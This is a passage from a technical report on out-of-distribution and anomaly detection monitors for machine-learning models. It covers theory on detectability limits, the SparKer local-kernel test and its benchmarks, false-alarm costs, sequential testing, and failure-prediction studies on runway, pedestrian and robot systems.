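| 1 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.859 |

The best α changes with the number of features. With one feature, the plain ratio is easy to estimate, and smoothing only discards information. With ten features, the estimate is noisier, so smoothing helps slightly. This gain is small compared with the loss from adding features, even though the anomalies are equally far from the reference mean in every row.

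Inverting the ratio also helps. If a fraction ε of the inspected data are anomalies and the rest are normal inputs, the ratio of reference density to inspected density, p/q, can never exceed 1/(1 − ε), so it has no extreme peaks in the tail. Yamada and colleagues likewise advise putting the distribution that covers the wider region in the denominator. But inverting the ratio doesn't make up for missing data. In a region with no reference inputs, the estimate will be close to zero whether the true reference probability is zero or 3 in 10,000.

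### False alarms on rare normal inputs

One safeguard is to flag every input far from the reference data, regardless of its learned ratio. This catches distant anomalies but also raises false alarms on rare, legitimate inputs such as the LaPerm cat.

Researchers study this problem with "long-tailed" data sets, in which a few classes have most of the training images. The tail here consists of the rare classes, which need not lie at the edge of feature space. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) use a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. If the most common class has 5,000 images, the rarest has 50, and the three rarest together make up about 2% of the training data. When they trained a network on these images with outlier exposure, its features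 for rare classes such as horses, ships and trucks overlapped heavily with its features for out-of-distribution images from CIFAR-100.

An overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate on rare classes. Suppose a monitor flags 3% of images from the seven most common classes and 40% from the three rarest. If images arrive in the same proportions as in training, the overall rate is only 3.8%. On a test set with equal numbers from every class, it is 14%. Udayangani and colleagues test on equal numbers, which makes failures on rare classes easy to see but does not give the false-alarm rate an operator would experience.

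Their method starts with a network pre-trained on a larger dataset, so that it already has useful features for classes with few training images. It adjusts the network's internal averages and variances to the new data, links each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space, and trains a second network that combines each image's features with those of its neighbours. They report that this improves FPR over the best earlier method by 12.6% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 8.5% on long-tailed CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the rare classes improved by 10.6% and 13.0%, respectively.

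These gains are substantial, but most detectors need only a single image, while this method builds a graph at test time from a collection of normal and foreign images. The score of one image can therefore depend on which others are in the collection. Pre-training may help mainly because the larger dataset has more pictures of ships and trucks. If so, the method is partly a way to get the missing reference data.

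Training on outliers requires care when some classes are rare. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) argues that the equal probabilities used in outlier exposure are a poor target when classes differ greatly in size, and describes a separate class for outliers as the straightforward alternative. Its method also sorts the training outliers by whether they resemble common classes, rare classes or neither, and trains on common and rare classes differently.

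Even the rarest class in these experiments has at least a few labelled examples. A legitimate kind of input with no examples is harder to handle, because nothing in the reference sample distinguishes it from an anomaly. If a monitor receives 100,000 inputs a day and flags everything in a region that contains none of its 10,000 reference inputs, that region could produce up to 30 false alarms a day and still be consistent with the reference data. With 100,000 reference inputs and none in the region, the limit would fall to three. An operator can add flagged inputs to the reference sample after checking that they are normal, but any anomaly that passes the check will make later anomalies of the same kind harder to detect.

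## How do a network's inductive biases decide what it detects?

Where a sample of normal inputs has few or no points, the model's inductive biases determine how a monitor treats new inputs, because the sample alone cannot. These biases are the assumptions in the model's architecture, training and features that favour some solutions over others. Earlier examples are the flows that assign high likelihood to almost any smooth image, and the classifier whose features omit what distinguishes dogs from cats.

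Changing a network's architecture changes which out-of-distribution inputs a monitor misses. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that replaced the convolutional layers of the flow model Glow with fully connected ones. Detection improved on the pairs of image datasets that had been difficult, even though the new model fit normal images less well.

### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues prove that no choice of biases works against every foreign source. Their theorem covers any monitor that reduces a single input x to a score φ(x) and decides from the score alone, even if the monitor knows the reference distribution p exactly. The proof constructs a foreign distribution q that the monitor cannot detect:

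1. Draw a normal input and note its score.
2. Replace it with another input that has the same score, choosing among such inputs with different probabilities from those under p.
3. The replacements follow a distribution q that differs from p, but their scores are distributed exactly as before.
4. The monitor therefore flags the same share of foreign and normal inputs at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

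The proof requires only that different inputs can share a score, which is practically always the case when a monitor reduces thousands of pixel values to one number.

Suppose the reference is a standard normal distribution and the monitor scores each input by its distance from 0. A foreign source draws values from the same distribution but drops the minus signs. Every foreign input is positive, but distances from 0 have the same distribution in both sources, so the monitor does no better than chance. Scoring each input by its signed value gives an AUROC of 0.75 against this source, but only 0.5 against a wider normal distribution centred on 0.

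Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with two independent normal variables. Their foreign source flips the sign of the second variable whenever the two signs differ. The flip doesn't change any point's density under p, so neither a density score nor a typicality score can detect the change.

The theorem does not establish how likely such sources are in practice, and it applies only to single inputs. A batch test would quickly detect that 100 inputs in a row were positive, because it can compare the inputs themselves and not just their distances from 0.

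### When normal examples are enough

If no monitor works against every source, we can still ask which restrictions on the sources make success possible. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study learners that see only normal examples. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, some algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error possible for its class of models. One rate of improvement must hold for every pair of normal and foreign sources under consideration.

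Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned if normal and foreign inputs can come from any distributions, because the two may then overlap. Even if overlap is ruled out, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images meet that condition because only finitely many are possible, but this is little help in practice. A monitor could memorise every normal input it sees and flag everything else, and its false alarms would become rare once it had seen enough inputs. But a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, so no developer could collect enough examples. A more useful result is that detection is learnable for images when foreign ones clearly differ from normal ones in both subject and style (far OOD). Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect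 one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. In their "non-uniform" version, the learner must still reach any desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the unknown distributions. "Uniform" learning requires a number that the developer can state in advance. Their results for inputs with two or more features are:

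| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and foreign inputs never overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, within known limits | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum size |
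| They never overlap, and the normal region is convex | Impossible | Impossible |
| They never overlap, the normal region is convex, and normal inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible |

"Impossible" here means that no algorithm succeeds for every case allowed by the assumption. It may still succeed in many of them.

The first row fails because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many foreign sources. In one of Garov and Chaudhuri's examples, the correct rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and a learner cannot tell which one from normal examples. This example disproves a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work, that detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists in a sufficiently simple class. If a fraction α of inputs is foreign, no learner can guarantee an error below α(1 − α). With 1% foreign inputs, this bound is 0.99%,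 while a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of 1%.

The problem is much easier if normal and foreign inputs are known to be separated by a minimum distance τ. The learner accepts everything within τ of a normal example and flags the rest, which is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the normal region. But filling the region can take a huge number of examples. A square with sides of 10τ contains 100 cells of width τ, and a ten-dimensional cube with the same side length contains ten billion.

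Smoothness has a similar effect. If the density of foreign inputs is zero throughout the normal region and cannot change abruptly, few of them can lie just outside it.

If the region of normal inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the learner can accept everything in the convex hull of its examples. This fails if, say, 99% of normal inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, because the hull of a finite sample reaches the edge only at the sampled points. The monitor would then flag nearly all later inputs on the edge. Requiring the distribution of normal inputs to have a density rules this case out.

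These results clarify what a distance-based monitor assumes, but a developer cannot learn from normal examples how far away the foreign inputs will be. The possible cases in the table also exclude anomalies within the bulk of the normal data, because they all assume that normal and foreign inputs never overlap.

### Broad slopes and narrow bumps

A monitor that compares a batch with a reference sample has some data from the distribution it is inspecting, so it does not need a gap between normal and anomalous inputs. It still has to represent the difference between the two distributions with some family of functions. In NPLM, the learned likelihood-ratio test described earlier, a network's output f(x) estimates this difference as a log density ratio.

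If the mean of a standard normal shifts by 0.1, the log ratio is 0.1x − 0.005, a straight line with a gentle slope. A ReLU network needs only one or two units to describe this line over the range of the data. A localised anomaly is harder. Three units can produce a triangular bump of height 1 and half-width w around c:

[max(0, x − c + w) − 2 max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − w)] / w

The earlier batch with 5% of its inputs between 0.49 and 0.51 has a density ratio of about 8 in that range, so the bump must reach log 8, or 2.1. With w = 0.01, the bump's sides have a slope of about 210, 2,100 times steeper than the line for the global shift. Training must produce this slope and coordinate all three units, and a limit on the size of the weights can make that impossible. This fits Lei's mixed results, in which tighter limits helped detect a broad excess and looser limits helped detect a narrow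 peak.

A network needs more units to make a bump as the number of features grows. With two features, the same three units produce a ridge that runs across the whole plane. Two crossed ridges give a bump where they meet, but a second layer has to remove the rest of both ridges. With 100 features, this construction needs 300 units in the first layer, which has 30,300 parameters if it is fully connected. A Gaussian kernel describes a bump with 102 numbers: 100 for its centre, one for its height and one for its width.

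Narrow kernels have the opposite weakness. Approximating a gentle slope from −3 to 3 with kernels of width 0.5 takes about a dozen of them, all with suitable heights. Wide kernels can do it with fewer, so a kernel's width determines which departures can be described with only a few kernels.

The choice of test statistic also affects which anomalies are detected. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) show this in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* with self-organising maps, which place a set of prototype points where the reference data are densest. They compared two statistics on maps built in the same way, using the one-feature benchmark described earlier, with a peak in the bulk or in the tail. Averaging the inputs' distances to their nearest prototypes detected the bulk peak in 10% of batches and the tail peak in 64%. Counting how many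 inputs were closest to each prototype detected the bulk peak in 95% of batches and the tail peak in 7%.

### The cost of extra capacity

A more flexible model can describe more kinds of anomaly, but it also fits more of the noise in normal data. This makes the test statistic larger and more variable even when nothing has changed, so the operator has to raise the alarm threshold.

The chi-squared law gives an idea of the cost. Suppose it holds, and an anomaly adds 16 to the statistic's mean, which corresponds to four standard deviations for a test with only one parameter. At a 5% false-positive rate, the results are:

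| Fitted parameters | Alarm threshold | Share of batches with the anomaly detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 98% |
| 13 | 22.4 | 74% |
| 100 | 124 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 1,075 | 10% |

Even where the law fails, calibrating on simulated normal data still raises the threshold for a network that fits more noise. The calculation assumes that even the smallest model can describe the anomaly. If it cannot, extra parameters may help detection more than the higher threshold hurts it.

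### SparKer: a few competing kernels

Grosso and colleagues designed SparKer to find rare anomalies that lie among normal inputs. Its model of the log density ratio is

f(x) = Σ_i a_i k_i(x)² / Σ_j k_j(x), where k_i(x) = exp(−‖x − μ_i‖² / 2σ²)

Each kernel has its own centre μ_i and height a_i, and all of them have the same width σ. There are usually five kernels. A positive height describes an excess of inspected inputs, and a negative height a shortage.

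Dividing by Σ_j k_j(x) makes the kernels compete. Suppose two kernels have values of 0.8 and 0.2 at some input. An ordinary sum would give 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₂, but SparKer gives 0.64a₁ + 0.04a₂. The closer kernel's height counts 16 times as much as the other's, instead of four times.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Put the kernels at randomly chosen data points and set their heights to zero, so that f starts at zero everywhere.
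2. Train the centres and heights with NPLM's likelihood loss. Meanwhile, steadily reduce σ from twice the 99th percentile of the distances between data points to half the 1st percentile.
3. Save the model at several widths and calculate the test statistic for each.
4. Convert each statistic into a p-value by comparing it with results from anomaly-free data, then combine the p-values into one number, T.
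5. Compare T with its values on anomaly-free data to get the final p-value.

During training, inspected inputs attract a nearby kernel with a positive height, while reference inputs repel it. These effects roughly cancel where the two samples are distributed alike. A network of local kernels outputs zero wherever it has no kernel nearby, which is correct where the samples match, so it can use its few kernels on the regions that differ.

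#### Why the width shrinks

A narrow kernel cannot respond to an anomaly far from its centre, and a wide one cannot distinguish a small anomaly from its surroundings. Grosso and colleagues showed this using reference data clustered around −3 and 3 and a single anomaly at −10. A kernel with a fixed width of 1 moved to the anomaly. Kernels that were too wide did not settle on it, and ones that were too narrow moved toward it too slowly. Starting with a wide kernel and shrinking it solved both problems.

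They then added a weaker anomaly at −5 and used two kernels. Both kernels moved to −10 without competition, but with competition each found a different anomaly.

The theory behind this behaviour is limited. Grosso and colleagues prove that a kernel moves to an inspected input once that input is the only data point within the kernel's reach and no other kernel dominates there. This does not show that the input is anomalous. They give only a rough scaling argument for why kernels should usually avoid chance clusters of normal inputs. If kernels do move to such clusters, the test loses power, but its false-positive rate stays correct because the same thing happens in the anomaly-free runs.

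#### Combining the widths

The best width depends on the anomaly, so SparKer combines the results from several. If p_min is the smallest p-value, then

T = −½ log p_min − ½ × (average of log p over all widths)

Suppose five widths give p-values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4. The smallest contributes 2.3 and the average contributes 1.0, so T is 3.3. T includes p_min to detect anomalies that are visible at only one width, and the average to detect those that are moderately visible at many.

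Five independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.01 or less about 5% of the time by chance. Calculating T on anomaly-free data corrects for this. In most of their experiments, Grosso and colleagues resampled normal data to make 300 anomaly-free data sets and retrained the kernels on each one.

### Results on images and text

Grosso and colleagues tested SparKer on the striped textures that Li and colleagues had found hard to detect from a classifier's confidence. They mixed these textures with ImageNet photographs and represented each image by the 1,000 outputs of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When 1% of the images were striped, SparKer flagged 46% of batches at a 5% false-positive rate, while the baselines that target OOD inputs flagged less than 20%.

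Kernel positions can help an operator investigate an alarm. In one analysis, a monitor that flagged inputs with a high value of f flagged 92.5% of striped images and 1.1% of normal ones. The flagged normal images also had stripes, and the network classified the centres of the two most relevant kernels as "zebra". If 1% of the inputs were striped, slightly more than half of the flagged images would be normal.

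To test SparKer on text, Grosso and colleagues mixed lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* with imitations written by the language model Llama 3 70B. They used a separate network that represents the meaning of sentences to convert each line into 384 numbers. In samples of 1,000 lines, SparKer had almost full statistical power when 5% of the lines were imitations, at least five times that of the baselines.

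Llama's generated lines were repetitive, which made them easier for SparKer to detect because it looks for local clusters. Many began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), which never appears in the poem. Many others began with "E come quei che" ("and like those who"), which does. SparKer detected this repetition rather than machine authorship in general, so text from a more varied generator could be much harder to detect.

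The last of these experiments compared 10,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs with a reference set of 100,000 synthetic imitations made by a diffusion model. SparKer found a difference with a p-value of at most 0.005, or about 2.6 standard deviations. This does not test the claim about rare anomalies, because every synthetic image may differ slightly from real photographs, and nobody knows which images, if any, are anomalous.

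### Do sparsity, locality and competition suit rare anomalies?

Grosso and colleagues also ran controlled tests with known signals. The table gives the share of batches detected at a 5% false-positive rate. Each share is based on 100 repetitions per signal, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The "combined" version of SparKer combines tests with two and five kernels. NPLM uses 1,000 kernels with fixed centres, and the density score comes from a density model of the reference sample.

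| Signal | SparKer, 5 kernels | SparKer, combined | NPLM, kernels | MMD | Nearest-neighbour distance | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, peak in the bulk | 92% | 95% | 84% | 100% | 9% | 26% |
| One feature, peak in the tail | 80% | 78% | 59% | 8% | 55% | 29% |
| Two features, cluster in the bulk | 27% | 23% | 30% | 28% | 8% | 6% |
| Two features, cluster in an empty gap | 50% | 65% | 14% | 18% | 76% | 49% |
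| Two features, one of four groups wider | 44% | 40% | 71% | 21% | 96% | 97% |
| Two features, one of four groups narrower | 37% | 26% | 90% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Five features, narrow resonance | 47% | 64% | 47% | 7% | 35% | 31% |
| Five features, broad deformation | 35% | 64% | 51% | 9% | 85% | 92% |

The results support a weaker version of the claim. SparKer does well on small peaks and clusters, and its sensitivity varies less from signal to signal than the other methods' does. But it is no better than NPLM or MMD on signals in the bulk of the data when there are two features.

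It does poorly when one of the four groups becomes 10% wider or narrower, which changes the distribution of every input in that group. Grosso and colleagues expected this, since a few local kernels describe such a broad change poorly. The distance and density scores detect the widening easily but miss the narrowing completely, because narrowing moves inputs closer to other inputs and into denser regions.

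Grosso and colleagues go too far when they say that SparKer has the highest power of all methods on both kinds of five-feature signal. The density score detected the broad deformation in 92% of batches, compared with 71% for the best version of SparKer, which had only two kernels. With five kernels, the number they used for images and text, SparKer scored below the density score on three of the four five-feature signals they tested, although two of those gaps were small.

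Adding kernels gives the model more capacity, which can hurt or help detection. With five features, going from two kernels to five reduced detection of a resonance in the extreme tail from 70% to 32%. With one feature, the same change raised detection of the tail peak from 65% to 80%. More kernels fit more noise, but they also search the space faster. The combined version is therefore a safer choice for someone who does not know the anomaly in advance.

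The tests do not fully separate the effects of sparsity, locality and competition, because SparKer has fewer kernels than the kernel version of NPLM, its kernels can move and compete, their width shrinks during training, and its training loss is different. Learning a density ratio is not enough by itself, though. KLIEP, a standard ratio estimator, detected only 3% of the one-feature bulk peaks.

All of these comparisons come from SparKer's developers, some of whom also worked on NPLM. They calibrated every method the same way, so the false-positive rates are comparable, but they also chose the signals and baselines. The baselines did not include a neural-network classifier or the neural-network version of NPLM. In a stronger test, another group would choose the anomalies and hide them until the developers had fixed their settings.

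#### Flagging individual inputs

Grosso and colleagues also measured the share of individual anomalies each method flags when it flags 5% of normal inputs. They scored each input with a version of SparKer that had not been trained on that input. For the one-feature peak in the bulk, SparKer flagged 22% of the anomalies, while the four detectors based on distance or rarity flagged none. For the tail peak, SparKer flagged 94%, and the other four flagged all of them.

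In a batch with 90 anomalies and 2,000 normal inputs, the 22% detection rate means about 20 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Even a monitor using the exact density ratio would catch only about 57% of these anomalies at the same false-positive rate. The gap between 22% and 57% comes from having to learn the ratio, and the remaining 43% would be missed because the anomalies overlap with normal inputs.

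### Where local kernels should fail

The number of kernels limits how many separate anomalies SparKer can describe. One kernel can cover 50 anomalous inputs that form a single cluster, but if those inputs form 25 scattered pairs, five narrow kernels can cover only ten of them, and wider kernels will also include many normal inputs. The controlled comparisons used only one signal at a time, which suits a small number of kernels.

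Local kernels also score later inputs poorly when those inputs fall somewhere new. Far from every kernel, f is close to zero, so the estimated density ratio is close to 1 and the input looks normal. A ReLU network may extrapolate to an extreme ratio at the same point. An operator using local kernels therefore needs to retrain them on each batch or add a distance-based monitor to catch new kinds of distant input.

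#### The choice of embedding

SparKer works on an embedding, a list of numbers that another network produces for each input. It cannot separate anomalies from normal inputs that have the same embedding.

How local the kernels can be also depends on the embedding. With one standard normal feature, the rule for setting the width lowers it from about 7.3 to 0.009, which is narrow enough for a kernel to isolate a tiny interval. With 1,000 independent normal features, nearly all pairs of inputs are about 45 apart, and the width only falls from about 94 to 21. Even at its narrowest, a kernel centred on one input has a value of about 0.11 at a typical other input. An embedding with 1,000 features per image therefore doesn't guarantee local kernels, although real embeddings usually have related features and more varied distances, so their kernels can be more local than in this example.

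The scale of each feature also affects what SparKer detects, because SparKer uses the same width in every direction. Multiplying one feature by 100 would make it dominate the distances. A narrow anomaly in another feature could then become much harder to isolate, even though the true density ratio would not change.

An embedding can be suitable without explicitly containing the most useful feature. Grosso and colleagues left the combined mass of the two particles out of the five-feature collision data, although it is the best single measure for finding the signals. SparKer still detected the signals because the other measurements contain enough information to locate the unusual events. Grosso and colleagues leave open how to choose a good embedding for an unknown anomaly.

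## How do these monitors fail as safeguards on deployed systems?

OOD inputs are usually rare, so even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a deployed model receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are OOD. A detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of normal ones will raise 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 527 is true. At 30 seconds per alarm, a reviewer would need about 417 hours to check one day's alarms.

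For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 with no loss of detection. Setting a threshold that strict takes a lot of data. In a reference sample of 10,000 inputs, only about one score would lie above it, so a single odd input would determine the threshold. A stricter threshold also misses more foreign inputs. In the earlier example of two normal curves whose means are two standard deviations apart, a monitor that flagged large values detected 64% of foreign inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%. At a rate of one in 10,500, it would detect about 4%, and the operator would get four true alarms and 95 false ones a day.

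Sending every alarm to a second detector helps if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. A second detector with the same error rates would then leave 90 true alarms and 2,500 false ones. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because both detectors tend to flag rare but legitimate inputs.

### Testing every hour

Batch tests raise far fewer alarms, but false alarms still accumulate because the tests are repeated. Suppose an operator compares each hour's inputs with the reference sample, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Dividing the 5% among the 24 tests lowers this to about 5%, which is still about 18 days a year.

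A sequential test carries evidence over from one hour to the next. In one version, the operator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it every hour by a factor that depends on the new batch. The factor must average 1 on normal data and should tend to be larger after a shift. The operator raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of this happening on normal data is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

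For example, suppose the hourly test flags 5% of normal batches and 50% of shifted ones. The factor can be the probability of the test's result on shifted data divided by its probability on normal data. This is 0.5/0.05 = 10 after a flag and 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 after an hour without one. On normal data the factor averages 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.53 = 1. A single flag at the start raises the total only to 10, but a second flag in the next hour raises it to 100. If the inputs have already shifted when monitoring begins, the alarm comes after about five hours on average. An operator who reacted to every flag would respond after two hours on average, but would also react to all the false ones.

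This test is slow to detect a shift that starts late. On normal data the total typically shrinks by about 40% an hour, so after one day it is below 0.00001. If a shift starts at that point, the test takes about 19 hours to detect it.

The cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), long used in industrial quality control, solves this by resetting the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The operator gives up the lifetime guarantee, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. The threshold now controls how often that happens. With a threshold of 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The same shift takes eight or nine hours to detect on average, even if the total is at its lowest when the shift begins.

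Both methods assume that the hourly factor averages 1 on normal data, whatever happened in earlier hours. Using the same reference sample every hour can break this assumption. Suppose the test compares the mean of 1,000 new inputs with the mean of 1,000 reference inputs, and the reference mean happens to be 1.5 standard errors too low. The test then flags about 20% of normal batches instead of 5%, and the factor averages 2.4. A much larger reference sample helps, but waiting longer doesn't, because every new batch is compared with the same reference sample.

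### The delay from batching

If a system receives a million inputs a day, an hourly batch holds about 42,000, and the model has answered all of them by the time the test runs. A shift that starts halfway through the hour affects only half of the batch, so the test may not detect it until the next batch. Shorter batches reduce the wait but weaken the signal, which is half as strong when the test runs every 15 minutes instead of every hour.

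In a moving vehicle, collecting even a small batch takes too long to avoid some dangers. A camera recording 30 images a second fills a batch of 64 in about two seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 30 metres in that time. Consecutive video frames are also nearly identical, so 64 of them contain much less information than 64 independently chosen images.

Even a whole day's batch may not reveal the 100 OOD inputs if they are scattered or fall in a dense region.

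### Novelty and model error

So far, an alarm has counted as true if the input was OOD. But the operator of a safety system usually wants to know whether the model is about to make a mistake.

Suppose a model gets 270 of 9,000 familiar images wrong (3%) and 300 of 1,000 novel images wrong (30%). A perfect OOD detector would flag all the novel images and nothing else. It would catch 53% of the model's mistakes, and 70% of its alarms would be for images the model had handled correctly.

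*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) argued for detecting a model's errors directly instead of detecting out-of-distribution inputs. It introduced the "model scope", the set of inputs on which a model is accurate enough. Two models trained on the same data can therefore have different scopes. Dario and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, have since compared the two aims on the runway detector described at the start of this report.

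#### Finding the runway

Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, and counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, marked something else or drew its box too inaccurately. The detector was wrong on 20% of the images. They added three monitors:

- The domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within the approach path that the designers specified.
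- The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges, and rejects it if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model monitor looks at the detector's last-layer features. It stores the ranges that these features took when the detector was right in training, and rejects detections that fall outside them.

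They report each result as a share of all images. The table converts these figures into shares of the detector's errors and of its correct results:

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Model | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The OOD monitor did hardly better than rejecting images at random. It rejected 19% of all images, and a random choice of 19% would have caught 19% of the errors. The three monitors combined caught 48% of the errors, mostly because they rejected so many images. Three monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would together have caught about 42%. This weakens Dario and colleagues' argument that the monitors complement each other because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate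 catches.

Next, they corrupted the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise. The OOD monitor rejected far more images, including many that the detector got right. In the thickest fog, the detector was wrong on 29% of images. The monitor rejected 96% of these errors, but also 94% of the images the detector got right. With the weakest noise, it rejected almost every image, although the detector was still right on 68% of them. With medium frosted blur, it rejected 16% of the images the detector got wrong and 22% of those it got right, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

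The model monitor had the opposite problem. Under the strongest noise, the detector failed on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected only 6% of those failures. Heavy noise evidently disturbs both the detector and the features the monitor relies on. This supports Dario and colleagues' advice to check the input first and then the model's behaviour.

The study used a deliberately simple OOD monitor, and a better one might separate errors more clearly. It also required very accurate bounding boxes, which raised the error rate. Still, it concludes that the monitors reject too many good results for use in a safety-critical system.

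#### Missing a person

An object detector can fail by reporting nothing. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied a detector that had to find people in photographs. They called an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. The detector found 64.3% of the 10,777 people in 2,693 test photographs.

They fitted three OOD scores to the detector's internal features on safe training images: GRAM, the nearest-neighbour distance, and ViM, which measures the part of the features that lies outside their usual directions of variation. They compared these with their own monitor, KGFP, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe. KGFP also uses DINO, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabelled images. KGFP turns the detector's features and DINO's features into a list of 64 numbers each, and training makes the two lists point in similar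 directions for safe images and different directions for unsafe ones.

Each monitor rejects images that score above a threshold, which Zimmermann and colleagues set so that 5% of familiar images would trigger false alarms. They kept the same threshold for six new kinds of image: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | AUROC for unsafe images, familiar | AUROC, new kinds | People found in accepted images, familiar | People found, new kinds |
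|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| GRAM | 0.525 | 0.524 | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.543 | 0.689 | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 0.533 | 0.662 | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| KGFP | 0.929 | 0.803 | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On familiar photographs, the OOD scores were almost useless for predicting a missed person. The detector may miss a person half hidden behind a car, even though that is not a new kind of input. Two of the three scores did better on the new kinds of image, where unfamiliar inputs are often also the ones the detector gets wrong. ViM and the nearest-neighbour score even beat KGFP on sketches.

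KGFP has an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the OOD scores, it was trained on labelled failures. A simpler network trained on the same labels but with only DINO's features reached 69.1% on familiar images. Another with both sets of features, but with an ordinary output layer instead of a comparison of directions, reached 83.7%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from combining labelled failures with both sets of features.

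KGFP averaged 34.2% on new images in Zimmermann and colleagues' results, although they write in their conclusion that it reaches 85% on both familiar and new images. In the images that the best monitor accepted as safe, the detector still missed about two people in three. Bad weather was the most favourable case, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%.

The percentages also exclude everyone in the rejected images. A crowded image offers more chances to miss someone, so a monitor can improve its percentage by rejecting crowded images. On a busy street, a car could then hand over control just when many people are nearby. KGFP must also run a second large network on every image, and its developers have not yet measured the delay this adds.

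### Tests for harmful shift

Some tests track the model's performance rather than changes in its inputs. They raise an alarm only when the model's expected error, or another measure of loss, has risen. This avoids alarms about harmless changes, but someone has to measure the error or loss.

Suppose a model normally makes mistakes on 2% of inputs, and the operator has experts label 200 randomly chosen inputs each week. An alarm set at nine or more mistakes goes off in about 2% of weeks when the error rate hasn't changed. If the error rate rises to 6%, the alarm goes off in about 85% of weeks. The test works the same way for familiar and novel inputs and needs no measure of distance or density, but the operator must get correct labels soon after the model answers.

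*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents such a test for robots, which can often measure their own success. A gripper can check whether it has lifted an object, and a drone can record how close it came to an obstacle. The paper scores how badly each attempt went on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls a shift harmful if it raises the average score.

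The method first trains the robot's controller in a way that gives an upper bound B on its average cost in the training environments. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory, and it holds with a chosen probability, 99% in their experiments. The robot then makes n attempts in new environments, with an average cost of c. If c is above B, the p-value for "no harmful shift" is at most

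exp(−2n(c − B)²)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value.

For a simulated arm that had learned to pick up mugs, B was 0.1, so it should fail at most one time in ten. If it fails three times in four attempts, the p-value is at most exp(−2 × 4 × 0.65²), or 3.4%, which is low enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, they detected the harmful shift after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. Smaller increases in the failure rate take longer to detect, and a rate of 30% would need about 38 attempts.

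A second version of the test can return "harmful", "not harmful" or "unknown". Near the boundary it usually returns "unknown", which is more useful to an operator than a forced yes or no.

#### A harmless shift and an invisible one

Farid and colleagues also trained a drone controller to fly between obstacles, and compared their performance-based tests with two OOD scores, the maximum softmax probability and the largest logit. In one set of simulated environments, they changed the number and arrangement of the obstacles but left the drone's average performance almost unchanged. The softmax monitor flagged 100% of the batches of ten environments and the logit monitor flagged 98.6%, while the performance-based tests flagged 0.1%.

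They then flew a real drone in wind from a fan. The controller receives only a depth image, which does not show wind, so no monitor of its inputs or outputs could have detected the change. The cost-based tests raised an alarm in the strongest wind, about 5 metres a second.

The cost-based tests are more relevant but have less statistical power. When the shift was harmful but small, they detected it in fewer batches than the two OOD scores did. Ten real flights among more tightly spaced obstacles did not trigger an alarm at the 5% level, although the task was harder.

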